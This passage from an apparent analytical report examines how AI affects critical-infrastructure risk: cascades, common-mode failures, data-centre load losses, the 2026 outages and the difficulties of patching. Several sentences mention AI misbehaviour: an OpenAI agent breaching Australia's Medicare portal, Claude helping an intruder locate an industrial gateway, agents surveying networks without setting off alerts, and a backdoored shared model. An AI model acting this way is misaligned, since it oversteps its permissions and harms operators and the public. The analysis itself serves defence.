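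Agricultural losses can continue after an outbreak ends, because new animals have to be bred and raised, and a lost harvest can't be replaced until the next season. A natural outbreak of a pig disease that spread across China in 2018 and 2019 reduced the country's herd by around 40%, and pork prices more than doubled. Early detection is therefore very important, which makes the laboratories that test animals and crops part of the food system's defences.

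A small release can also close a facility for a long time. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and journalists. Five people died, including two workers at a mail centre in Washington. The centre stayed closed for more than two years while crews decontaminated it. The FBI concluded that a government scientist had sent the letters, although he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked without AI but had the training, materials and laboratory that most novices lack.

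People may stop using a service that still works. In August 2014, the city of Toledo, Ohio, told about 400,000 people not to drink the tap water after tests found a toxin from algae in Lake Erie. Boiling the water would have concentrated the toxin. Shops quickly ran out of bottled water, and the warning lasted for more than two days, although the pumps kept running. A false test result could have caused the same rush, and a forged warning might do so today without anyone tampering with the water or the laboratory. Even a true report could have a similar effect with medicines, if news of one contaminated batch led patients to refuse safe ones. A utility with a second laboratory ready to repeat the test can correct a false alarm within a day or so, but persuading people to drink the water again may take much longer.

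## How a local failure spreads between infrastructures

Infrastructures depend on one another's products, data and services, so a failure in one can spread to others, which is called a cascade. Infrastructures can also fail together because they share a need, such as healthy staff. An outbreak can strain a hospital and leave a waterworks without operators in the same week. AI can add links between systems and leave staff less time to react, but some of the best-documented recent cascades began with a broken lightning arrestor, badly tightened bolts and a new router.

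### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguishes physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependence. The small utility with its tank on a hill could have all four. The utility depends physically on the power company for the electricity that runs its pump. It has a cyber dependence on the telephone network, which carries the tank's level readings to the pump house. If the power line and the telephone cable cross a river on the same bridge, their dependence is geographic, because one flood can cut both.

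Logical dependence covers the remaining links, which usually arise from people's decisions, rules or prices. For example, a warning about a neighbouring town's water could drain the tank by prompting the utility's customers to fill their bathtubs, even though no pipe joins the two towns.

Rinaldi and colleagues cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite, which cut off service to most American pagers, including many that hospitals used to reach doctors. *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts a US commission's warning in the 1990s that such links could go unrecognised until a major failure. In August 2003, a blackout across much of the American Midwest and Northeast and the Canadian province of Ontario stopped Cleveland's water pumps, and parts of the city lost their water.

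### The input-output inoperability model

In 2001, the engineers Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang proposed a simple way to calculate how losses spread. They adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries buy from one another. Their version measures inoperability, the share of its normal output that a system can't deliver:

*x = Ax + c*

Here *x* lists the final loss in each system, *c* lists the losses that the original accident or attack causes directly, and *A* is a table of how strongly each system depends on the others.

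Suppose an attack removes 10% of a region's power. Water depends on power by 0.6, so the region also loses 6% of its water. Power depends on water by 0.1, perhaps because some power stations use it for cooling, so the missing water costs another 0.6% of power. That in turn costs another 0.36% of water, and the steps keep shrinking. Two equations give the end point directly:

*power loss = 0.1 × water loss + 10%*

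*water loss = 0.6 × power loss*

Putting the second equation into the first gives a power loss of 10% / (1 − 0.06), or about 10.6%. The water loss is six-tenths of that, about 6.4%.

The feedback adds little here because only 6% of each power loss returns to the power system (0.1 × 0.6). If the dependences were 0.6 and 0.9, 54% would return, and the region would lose 21.7% of its power and 19.6% of its water in the same attack. The losses also depend on which system is attacked. If the attack in the original example removed 10% of the water instead, the region would lose only about 1.1% of its power.

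The model leaves out time, thresholds and repair. It predicts some loss of water from any power cut, but the small utility's tank holds six hours of water, so its customers would keep their supply through a four-hour cut and lose it for the last six hours of a twelve-hour cut. A power line can run just below its limit for years, but its relay will disconnect it soon after the load exceeds that limit. Repair crews can shorten a failure, unless they need a telephone network that has also failed. Later versions of the model add recovery over time.

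*A* is also difficult to fill in. Analysts often estimate it from payments between industries, which are a poor guide to physical need. A power station may spend little on water and still have to shut down without it. The model is better for identifying which links matter most than for forecasting a particular blackout.

### When separate systems share a part

Two systems can fail together even if neither depends on the other. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail simultaneously because they share a component. Nuclear engineers have long used the beta-factor model to estimate the chance of this. Beta (*β*) is the share of each system's failures that comes from the shared component, and *p* is the chance that a given system fails:

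*P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

The first term is the chance that the shared component fails, and the second is the chance that both systems fail separately.

Suppose two control rooms each have a 0.01 chance of losing their computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both lose them is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If a tenth of each room's failures come from a shared component, the chance is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times higher. With three control rooms, the shared component makes the chance of losing all three about a thousand times higher. Each control room is as reliable as before, so inspecting only one would not reveal the difference.

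Under the same formula, halving the failures that the two control rooms do not share lowers the chance of losing both only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010. Cutting the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth lowers it to about 0.0002. An organisation that wants a reliable backup should therefore check what the backup has in common with the main system before paying for better parts.

An AI model can be the shared component. Two power companies might buy assistants from different suppliers without knowing that both suppliers use the same underlying model. Thapa and colleagues argue that a single compromise of such a model, or of a shared library, document collection or update channel, could affect many operators at once. This is plausible, but nobody has published a value of beta for AI in infrastructure. Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake on the same input, but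 two power companies will usually give them different inputs. A faulty update, or a backdoor with a common trigger, could still affect both companies.

Sharing a service can also reduce downtime. Suppose ten utilities run their own servers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they all move to a cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time, each utility has a tenth as much downtime, but all ten lose their servers at once and can't help one another. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much they rely on one another in an emergency.

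Ordinary software has already caused common-mode failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. These organisations were all affected because they had installed the same product, not because they relied on one another's computers. In the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, several victims shared a weakness of this kind because contractors had set up their networks in similar ways.

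### The five-part framework

In a paper published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure into five parts. They screened 250 sources, kept 226 and counted how many contained evidence on each part.

| Part | Question | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What does AI newly let attackers and defenders do? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an attacker get in through data, models or suppliers? | 65 |
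| Cross-system propagation | How does a failure involving AI spread to other systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what actually controls the outcome under stress? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from the failure? | 35 |

A source could count towards more than one part, so the figures add up to more than 226. Only 23 sources, or about 10%, had evidence on spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues caution that the counts measure how much has been published, not how often incidents happen. They say evidence is scarce because such cascades are hard to observe and AI's role in them is hard to confirm. Researchers also tend to build test systems with clear boundaries, which leave out the links between organisations.

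The parts are useful because one incident can involve several of them. In the scenario where an AI assistant gives a grid operator a false line limit, an attacker gets in through a document and the operator loses effective control. The failure spreads to other systems only if line B's disconnection cuts off something else or another tool reuses the false note. A company that studied only the assistant would miss this spread.

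Thapa and colleagues describe four ways failures could spread. An AI system's mistake can spread through existing dependences between infrastructures, for example when a bad demand forecast leads to a bad plan for running power stations. Automated decisions can spread the mistake before staff can react. Shared models can fail in many places at once. Protective systems can make a disturbance worse when their responses reinforce one another.

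A draining water tank can take hours to fail, which leaves operators time to respond, but protective relays on a power grid act in a fraction of a second without AI. The contrast that Thapa and colleagues draw between fast AI-driven spread and slow physical failures therefore holds for the tank but often not for the grid. AI would shorten the response time most in work that people still do slowly, such as scheduling repairs or approving a purchase.

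The sorting also depended on judgement, and the researchers chose the five parts before they read the sources. Their search ended in January 2026, so it missed that year's largest outages.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Data centres run AI models and much of the internet, and they use a lot of electricity. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them. On July 10, 2024, data centre demand on the grid there fell by about 1,500 MW within 82 seconds. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved.

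The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor on a transmission line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried to switch it back on three times from each end. This is normal practice because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. The arrestor's fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited again on each attempt. Each of the six short circuits lasted at most 66 thousandths of a second but cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

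Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage drops. One common type of backup system returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of the data centres also had controls that counted the disturbances. After three within a minute, a typical control scheme moved a site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid at the third voltage drop and stayed off for hours.

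This was a common-mode failure caused by a shared rule. An owner who disconnects from an unreliable supply is protecting valuable equipment, and one data centre doing so would hardly affect the grid. But when dozens follow nearly the same rule, they disconnect together. The failure also fits Thapa and colleagues' point about protective systems, although no AI made the decision to disconnect.

The sudden drop in demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to as much as 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. NERC concluded that neither rise threatened the grid's reliability, so Data Center Dynamics' headline about narrowly avoided power cuts overstated the danger. But NERC was concerned that grid planners had prepared for suddenly losing large power stations and not for suddenly losing so much demand.

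A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW, but NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The article also reports that the loss was compared to a large nuclear plant coming online all at once without warning.

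The largest event so far on PJM's grid came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after another transmission line failed in northern Virginia. Dominion, the local power company, has preliminarily attributed the failure to overheating caused by badly tightened bolts. The lost demand was less than 4% of PJM's total but about 22% of demand in Dominion's area.

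According to Dominion's timeline, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected about 24 seconds after the line first failed, and another 1,099 MW disconnected 67 seconds later. PJM says the first loss raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. That would make the second loss a small cascade. But the second loss also came ten seconds after the last attempt to switch the line back on, so the data centres may have been reacting to another voltage drop. The cause can't be determined from the order of events alone.

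The grid coped, with frequency peaking at 60.092 Hz, well below the 61.6 Hz at which generators began to disconnect in Huang and colleagues' simulations. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, less than the 30 the rules allow. Data centre owners reconnected within half an hour. Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that NERC has also reviewed a similar event in Texas.

PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" when protective equipment clears a fault normally, as it did in July 2026. A rule could require them to ride through such faults, either by continuing to draw power or by returning to the grid promptly. Owners would have to accept a greater risk to their equipment or pay for equipment that tolerates the disturbance.

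Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to propose standards for large computing sites by the end of the year (NERC, 2026). The proposed rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent regulators separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Wharton expected NERC's first standards to cover connection requirements and technical data, with minimum ride-through rules following in 2027. A similar fault before then could therefore have a similar effect.

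The evidence from the three Virginia events does not show how much of the lost demand was for AI. The data centres also handled other computing, and the mechanism would be the same without AI. By the removal test, AI was therefore not essential to these events, but new AI data centres add demand that may follow the same rules, which could make the next event larger. The appliance botnets in the earlier simulations would also shift demand suddenly, but an attacker would have to take control of a vast number of small devices.

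### The November 2026 outages

Technical failures hit several large organisations between November 11 and 17, 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the affected companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, though they looked to many people like one attack. An attacker breached an unclassified CIA system that month, but nobody has publicly connected the breach to the outages.

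| Date | Organisation | Reported cause | How far the failure spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | Email and office software worldwide |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Installation of a router | All US departures, for more than four hours |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Payments involving several other banks |
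| November 17 | Apple | Internal update | Apple's own services |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching | An internal classified network |

The FAA's failure is the clearest example of a fault spreading through a network. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On November 13 a technician forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line. According to AP's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026), this sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and across the network, making radar and communications unstable at 17 important air traffic control centres. The FAA stopped flights for safety. The fault reached the control centres through cyber dependence and the airlines through logical dependence, since most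 of the grounded aircraft could still fly.

The cause remains in dispute. The contractor said incompatible routers had flooded the network, according to AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). If the contractor is right, repairing the fibre line alone would not prevent a repeat. In both accounts, a change at one remote site could disrupt the whole country because nothing on the network stopped the flood.

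AI has a stronger connection to the NSA outage. In October, an alert warned of serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, failed to restart after staff patched them. The NSA said only that the network went down during routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account.

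*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from such a repair. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The evidence therefore supports an indirect role for AI at the NSA and perhaps at some banks, but not at Microsoft or the FAA.

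Clayton told lawmakers that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some experts found this account plausible. Arun Sundararajan of New York University said that people now find flaws much faster but haven't sped up repairs to match. His colleague Vasant Dhar objected that nobody had "fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. The official explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened at each organisation.

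Patching more often can cause more outages, even when each patch is installed carefully. If each patch has a 1% chance of stopping a system, the chance of at least one outage in a year is about 4% with four patches and about 33% with 40. But delaying patches would leave known flaws open to attackers. An operator can reduce both risks by installing a patch on one system first and checking that it restarts. If ten utilities install the same faulty patch on the same night, they can all fail at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

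### Failures that stayed local

Most of the damage in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 did not spread between infrastructures. The attacks on the Polish heat and power plant, the waterworks in Braham and the small British generator are not known to have disrupted any other infrastructure. Apple's faulty update in November 2026 disrupted the company's own services, and none of that month's outages is publicly reported to have cut off power or water.

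Local failures stay local because stored water and batteries give operators time to respond, spare generators replace lost supply, and staff can work by hand. Separate networks keep a fault from reaching other sites, which is why the wrong setting on the Polish grid company's mobile network was so serious. A short failure won't reveal the limits of these protections. If the small utility, the hospital and the telephone company all have emergency generators but rely on the same fuel truck, all three may pass a two-hour test and fail together on the second day of a blackout.

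The public record is a poor guide to how often cascades happen. A pump that stops for an hour rarely makes the news, while a nationwide grounding of flights leads to congressional hearings, so famous cases make spreading failures look more common than they are. Cascades can also be undercounted, because an organisation may record only its own part of one and never learn that the trouble began with a supplier. Records of small failures and near misses, including what stopped them, would help planners estimate the dependences in *A* and the shared causes in *β* much better than another list of disasters would.

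## Does convergence raise the overall risk?

Most of the failures of 2025 and 2026 stayed local, and few depended on AI. Some researchers had expected much worse. Eleonore Pauwels, for example, argued in 2019 that combining AI with other dual-use technologies could endanger whole societies.

### Pauwels's argument

*The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels, 2019), a report for United Nations University, describes AI combining with biotechnology, robotics, cyber tools and 3D printing. These combinations were spreading to many governments, companies and private groups, and Pauwels thought international bodies had few ways to anticipate the results.

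Pauwels was more concrete in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*, a World Economic Forum article of the same year. It starts with the study in which software added and removed tumours in hospital scans. She expected attackers to corrupt other data that people rely on, such as genetic databases and the instructions that run drug laboratories. She also complained that officials governed most of these fields separately and so overlooked dangers that arise between them.

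The article describes a four-step scenario that Pauwels calls "likely". Attackers first corrupt the data in an automated laboratory and contaminate stocks of medicine. They then use a cloud laboratory to make a drug-resistant bacterium, which they spread over farms or water systems by drone. Finally, they flood social media with warnings about contaminated antibiotics. Pauwels thinks the worst damage would be to people's trust in hospitals, food and government.

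She doesn't set out her reasoning step by step, but the conclusion that convergence raises the overall risk seems to need five premises:

1. Some people, groups or governments want to do serious harm.
2. A lack of expertise across several fields has held them back.
3. AI now supplies much of that expertise.
4. Infrastructure offers targets they can reach.
5. Defenders gain less from AI than attackers do, or gain it more slowly.

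### Motive and missing expertise

There is little doubt that some attackers want to damage critical infrastructure. The attackers who damaged controllers at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 had no apparent purpose except destruction. In testimony to the House science committee, Nicole Tisdale quoted a 2025 US intelligence assessment that the country's water infrastructure "has become a more common target".

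A few groups determined to damage infrastructure are enough to create a risk. A sceptic could answer that most intruders want money or information, and that governments able to black out a country usually hold back for fear of retaliation, but that fear counts for less once a war has begun. Harm can also occur without a motive, as the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed.

Missing expertise is a weaker explanation for the lack of disasters. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine required several kinds of specialist, but the July 2026 attacks on American water systems needed only exposed controllers and weak passwords. An attacker who can already lock a pump's controller gains little from a language model. Experts interviewed by Sabin (2026) in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* said that AI saves attackers time and study but doesn't change their basic way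 of getting in.

The premise holds better for precise damage, such as ruining a machine, than for switching it off. Even then, attackers may prefer the simple method. Suppose it costs $500 to stop a pump for an hour and $50,000 to destroy it. Few attackers would pay to destroy it, but more would if AI cut that price to $5,000, especially once utilities had replaced their default passwords and the cheap attack no longer worked. Attackers therefore prefer simple methods partly because they cost less, and AI can change that.

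### What AI supplies

The evidence that AI supplies expertise is strong for software. Booz Allen's AI agents moved equipment in an unfamiliar industrial laboratory, and Claude identified the industrial gateway for an intruder in Monterrey who showed no real knowledge of such systems. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals closely before they could target it.

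Physical and organisational work is harder to hand over to AI. Someone still has to buy parts, keep cells alive or get a drone to the right place. The largest laboratory trial found no significant gain for novices with AI. A group also has to recruit people, pay them and keep them quiet.

AI might make an attack easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people needed. If each of ten conspirators independently has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, compared with about 10% for two conspirators. Nobody has documented an infrastructure plot in which AI reduced the number of conspirators, though the Monterrey intruder left much of the programming to Claude. A smaller group also has fewer people to do physical work, so the advantage is greatest for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

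In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says AI agents can already survey a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Irregular's evasion tests suggest they are still unreliable at this.

### Targets within reach

Attackers can find plenty of exposed equipment, and many operators would struggle to work without it. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This standard is demanding, because a plant that could maintain 90% of its output by hand would fail it. The survey result still suggests that the quick recovery in Braham, Minnesota, would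 be hard to repeat in a longer attack.

However, the easiest targets to reach are often the least important. The Polish wind and solar farms were easy to enter, but the grid could have done without them that day. Large systems have reserves, and their owners can afford security staff. The premise therefore supports a forecast of many small outages better than one of a single national disaster. Small outages can still add up if attackers hit dozens of waterworks at once.

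### The four-step scenario as a chain

Pauwels's scenario succeeds in full only if all four steps do. Nobody knows the real chances, so suppose that each step has a 0.3 chance of success and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing the chain is

*0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081*, or 0.8%.

If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 0.5, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.0625, or 6.3%. A modest gain at each step has multiplied the total by nearly eight, but the attack still fails 15 times out of 16. The scenario can sound alarming or remote depending on whether only the eightfold increase or only the 6.3% is quoted. Both figures assume that someone attempts the attack.

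Readers may overestimate how likely the scenario is because it is detailed. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although a story can't be more probable than any of its parts. Pauwels's word "likely" is hard to defend for a scenario that requires four difficult steps in sequence.

AI is also unlikely to help equally at every step. It can write false messages and code for cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence that it helps with laboratory work, and a farm drone can fly a preset route without it. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.5 for only the two digital steps, corrupting the data and spreading the messages, the overall chance is 2.3%, less than three times the original figure.

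The assumption of independence matters more. A well-funded group with good scientists would probably do better than average at every step. Suppose one group in five has a 0.9 chance at each step and the rest have 0.15. The average chance per step is still 0.3, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes the chain is about 13%, or 16 times the original 0.8%. Nearly all of that comes from the capable fifth. Correlation can also work against attackers. If the corrupted data leads the laboratory to call the police, every later step becomes harder.

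Retries also change the result. An attacker who gets three independent tries at each step has a 66% chance of passing that step and a 19% chance of completing the chain. But if every failure means starting over, three attempts at the whole chain give only a 2.4% chance of completing it. Digital steps are easier to repeat because a failed login may go unnoticed and takes almost no resources. A drone that crashes near a reservoir leaves evidence and alerts guards.

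The low probability that the whole chain succeeds is less reassuring when part of it can do harm alone. False messages could empty shops of bottled water even if no bacterium were released, and corrupted data could ruin a batch of medicine without a drone. If two attackers acted independently, one trying each attack with a 30% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance that at least one succeeded. Planners would therefore do better to prepare for the separate attacks than for the full chain. Many of those preparations, such as checking laboratory results independently, would also break the chain.

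### Pauwels's expectations seven years later

Pauwels mostly wrote that things "could" or "may soon" happen, so events can't strictly prove her wrong, but they can show which of her expectations were useful. The table also draws on her earlier article for a United Nations magazine (2018).

| Expectation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Powerful tools spread beyond governments' control | Largely borne out; anyone can download open-weight models and many biological design tools |
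| Forged videos and images mislead the public | Borne out, though the best-known scares were short |
| Forged scans cause wrong treatment | Shown in tests; no publicly known attack on patients |
| Attackers corrupt national genetic databases | No publicly known case |
| Attackers combine laboratories, drones and false messages | No publicly known case |
| Poorer countries become the first targets | Unclear |

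Her expectations about forgery were the most accurate. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, and in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. Officials quickly exposed both as fakes.

Pauwels's expectations about biological data were less accurate. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, found no reported attack on the open genetic databases that cyberbiosecurity specialists worry about. Thieves targeted personal data instead. They used passwords that customers had reused from other websites to get into the genetic testing company 23andMe, where they took ancestry data on about seven million people and offered some of it for sale at $1 to $10 per account. In a later paper, *Cybersecuring the Modern Bioeconomy*, Pauwels still warns that convergence could expose scientific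 systems to manipulation.

It is hard to tell whether poorer countries have suffered first, because richer ones publish more about their incidents. Most of the well-documented attacks on industrial equipment in 2025 and 2026 were in the United States, Poland and Israel. The intrusion with the best-documented use of AI was in Mexico.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Fouad also objects that advocates of cyberbiosecurity present the threat as new, describe unprecedented disasters and use the novelty to ask for research money. She compares this with the "Cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings that began in the 1990s. The predicted catastrophes did not happen, but governments gave their armies and intelligence agencies a larger role in computer security, and people paid less attention to everyday harm such as stolen medical records.

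Much of the evidence about AI and infrastructure also comes from interested parties. Frenos, Dragos and Forescout sell security for industrial systems, and AI companies sell models to defenders who are worried about what those models can do. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. Some of the checks are reassuring. Dragos drew cautious conclusions about Monterrey, although it would profit from alarm. The UK's AISI, which sells nothing, found in its tests the same rapid improvement in AI hacking that companies report.

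If a prediction failed in the past, that is weaker evidence against it now when the technology has changed. No one in the 1990s could cheaply rent a program that takes over a simulated company network. But Fouad's point about priorities holds even if AI makes a catastrophe more likely, because a utility that spends its small budget on exotic threats may leave its default passwords in place.

### AI for finding and repairing flaws

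Defenders have one large advantage, which is that a software company can study its own code before releasing it and can repair a flaw for all of its customers at once. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave the makers of important software early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and repair flaws in their code.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier AI model. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

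Repairs have been much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check.

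In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records with its totals. The main list marked only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed. That is 0.8% of all findings, but about 8% of the roughly 2,500 that maintainers had received. The second percentage is the fairer measure of repair, because maintainers can't fix findings they haven't been shown. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the list.

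Garrity also found that Claude overrated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Fewer flaws therefore need urgent repair than the headline totals suggest. Garrity's company sells information about flaws, but his counts come from Anthropic's public records.

Companies that repair their own code have done better than open-source projects. Anthropic says customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects seem to be limited mainly by how much time people have to check reports and write repairs, and a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't give them more time.

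### Why repair takes longer in OT

Patching shared software may be only the first step in protecting equipment such as a pump. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and the library's maintainers patched it. The manufacturer of any industrial device that contains such a library then has to include the patch in an update. The utility has to learn of the update, test it and schedule a time to stop the equipment. Some older controllers will never get an update because their makers no longer support them.

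Suppose a waterworks controller receives four security patches a year but can be stopped to install them only once a year. If the patches arrive evenly, each waits six months on average, so about two published flaws are unpatched at any time (4 × 0.5). If AI raises the number of patches to 40 a year, about 20 are unpatched. An office that receives 40 patches a year and installs each within a week would have fewer than one.

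Finding flaws in a controller's software doesn't add new ones, but a published patch shows attackers where to look, and AI can help them turn that information into an attack. Faster discovery can therefore make an office safer while putting a waterworks at greater risk until it installs the patch. Installing every patch immediately isn't safe either, since hurried patching caused outages in November 2026.

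OT owners can avoid some of this delay with protections that don't depend on a patch, such as taking controllers off the open internet, replacing default passwords and practising manual operation. Anthropic similarly recommends strong logins and detailed logs. AI can also help with this work. The only technician in a small town can learn about an obscure controller from the same model that could explain it to an intruder. Experts told Alspach that AI gives defenders new ways to protect systems that have always been hard to secure.

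### Help for utilities in 2026

Several programmes now offer such help. A June 2 executive order set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the US government and AI companies to work on repairs, according to S&P Global. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The American Public Power Association, which represents local electricity utilities, started a programme to assess its members' OT as well as their office systems.

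On August 31 the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial in Texas. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* says the trial is meant to defend the water systems that 31 million Texans depend on. Companies including Microsoft, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks give utilities free security and AI tools, according to GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot*. The aim is to "find out what works", as quoted in CyberScoop's *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector*, so it is too early to treat the trial as evidence that any of the measures work.

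AI companies have their own programs to help defend infrastructure. Through Daybreak for America, OpenAI offers its models to water systems, electricity providers and local governments, and the program includes a pilot to train state and local security staff (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). In October Anthropic began bringing Claude to OT defenders through 11 firms (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). Working through firms that already serve utilities makes sense, because a waterworks with three employees may have nobody to run a new tool or judge its advice.

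Money and staff remain the main limits. Many water utilities lack both, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, which would normally link utilities with technology companies.

Rules have not filled the gap. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security at water utilities during the Biden administration, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The American Water Works Association, which had joined that challenge, wrote to Congress after the July attacks to ask for more federal support, describing water utilities as "historically under-resourced" (AWWA, 2026). The description is fair, and the lack of resources also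 explains why free software alone may achieve little.

The premise that defenders gain less from AI than attackers is therefore true of only some defenders. Browser makers and large companies may already gain as much as their attackers do, while small OT operators are probably falling behind. AI combined with exposed controllers has thus likely raised the overall risk, mainly of short outages at small operators.

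Uneven defensive gains can raise the overall risk. Suppose a large power company and a group of small waterworks start with equal expected losses, and AI doubles the number of serious attempts against both. The power company uses AI to halve the share of attempts that succeed, so its expected loss stays the same. The waterworks get no defensive benefit from AI, so their expected loss doubles and the combined loss rises by half. To bring the total back to its original level, the power company would have to stop every attack, while the waterworks would only have to halve the share that succeed against them. For some waterworks, that might require only changing passwords and taking a controller off the internet.

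## Why specialists struggle to share an understanding of these risks

One technician can fix some failures, for example by changing a waterworks' passwords, but others involve several kinds of specialist, each of whom may see only part of what went wrong. Specialists have a shared understanding if they have enough common terms, evidence and priorities to act together. They can agree to stop a shipment, for example, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

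### One spoiled vaccine batch and four reports

In this invented case, a factory grows a vaccine in a tank of living cells. On Tuesday night an intruder alters the readings from the tank's acidity sensor. The controller corrects a problem that doesn't exist, and the cells die. An AI model that compares each batch with earlier ones raises an alarm, but nobody sees it. On Friday the batch fails its quality test, the factory throws it away, and four people investigate.

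| Specialist | Measures | Reports | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity analyst | Logins, altered files, number of computers affected | An intruder first used a supplier's account three weeks ago; the account is now closed | Which batches the factory made in those three weeks |
| Biosafety officer | Staff exposure, air pressure in the rooms, treatment of waste | Nothing escaped and nobody fell ill | The air pressure readings come from the same network |
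| Plant engineer | Acidity, cell growth, value of the batch | The instrument failed, at a cost of $2 million | Someone altered the data |
| AI evaluator | How often the model detects altered data in test files | The model catches 92% of altered batches | Nobody watches its alarms at night |

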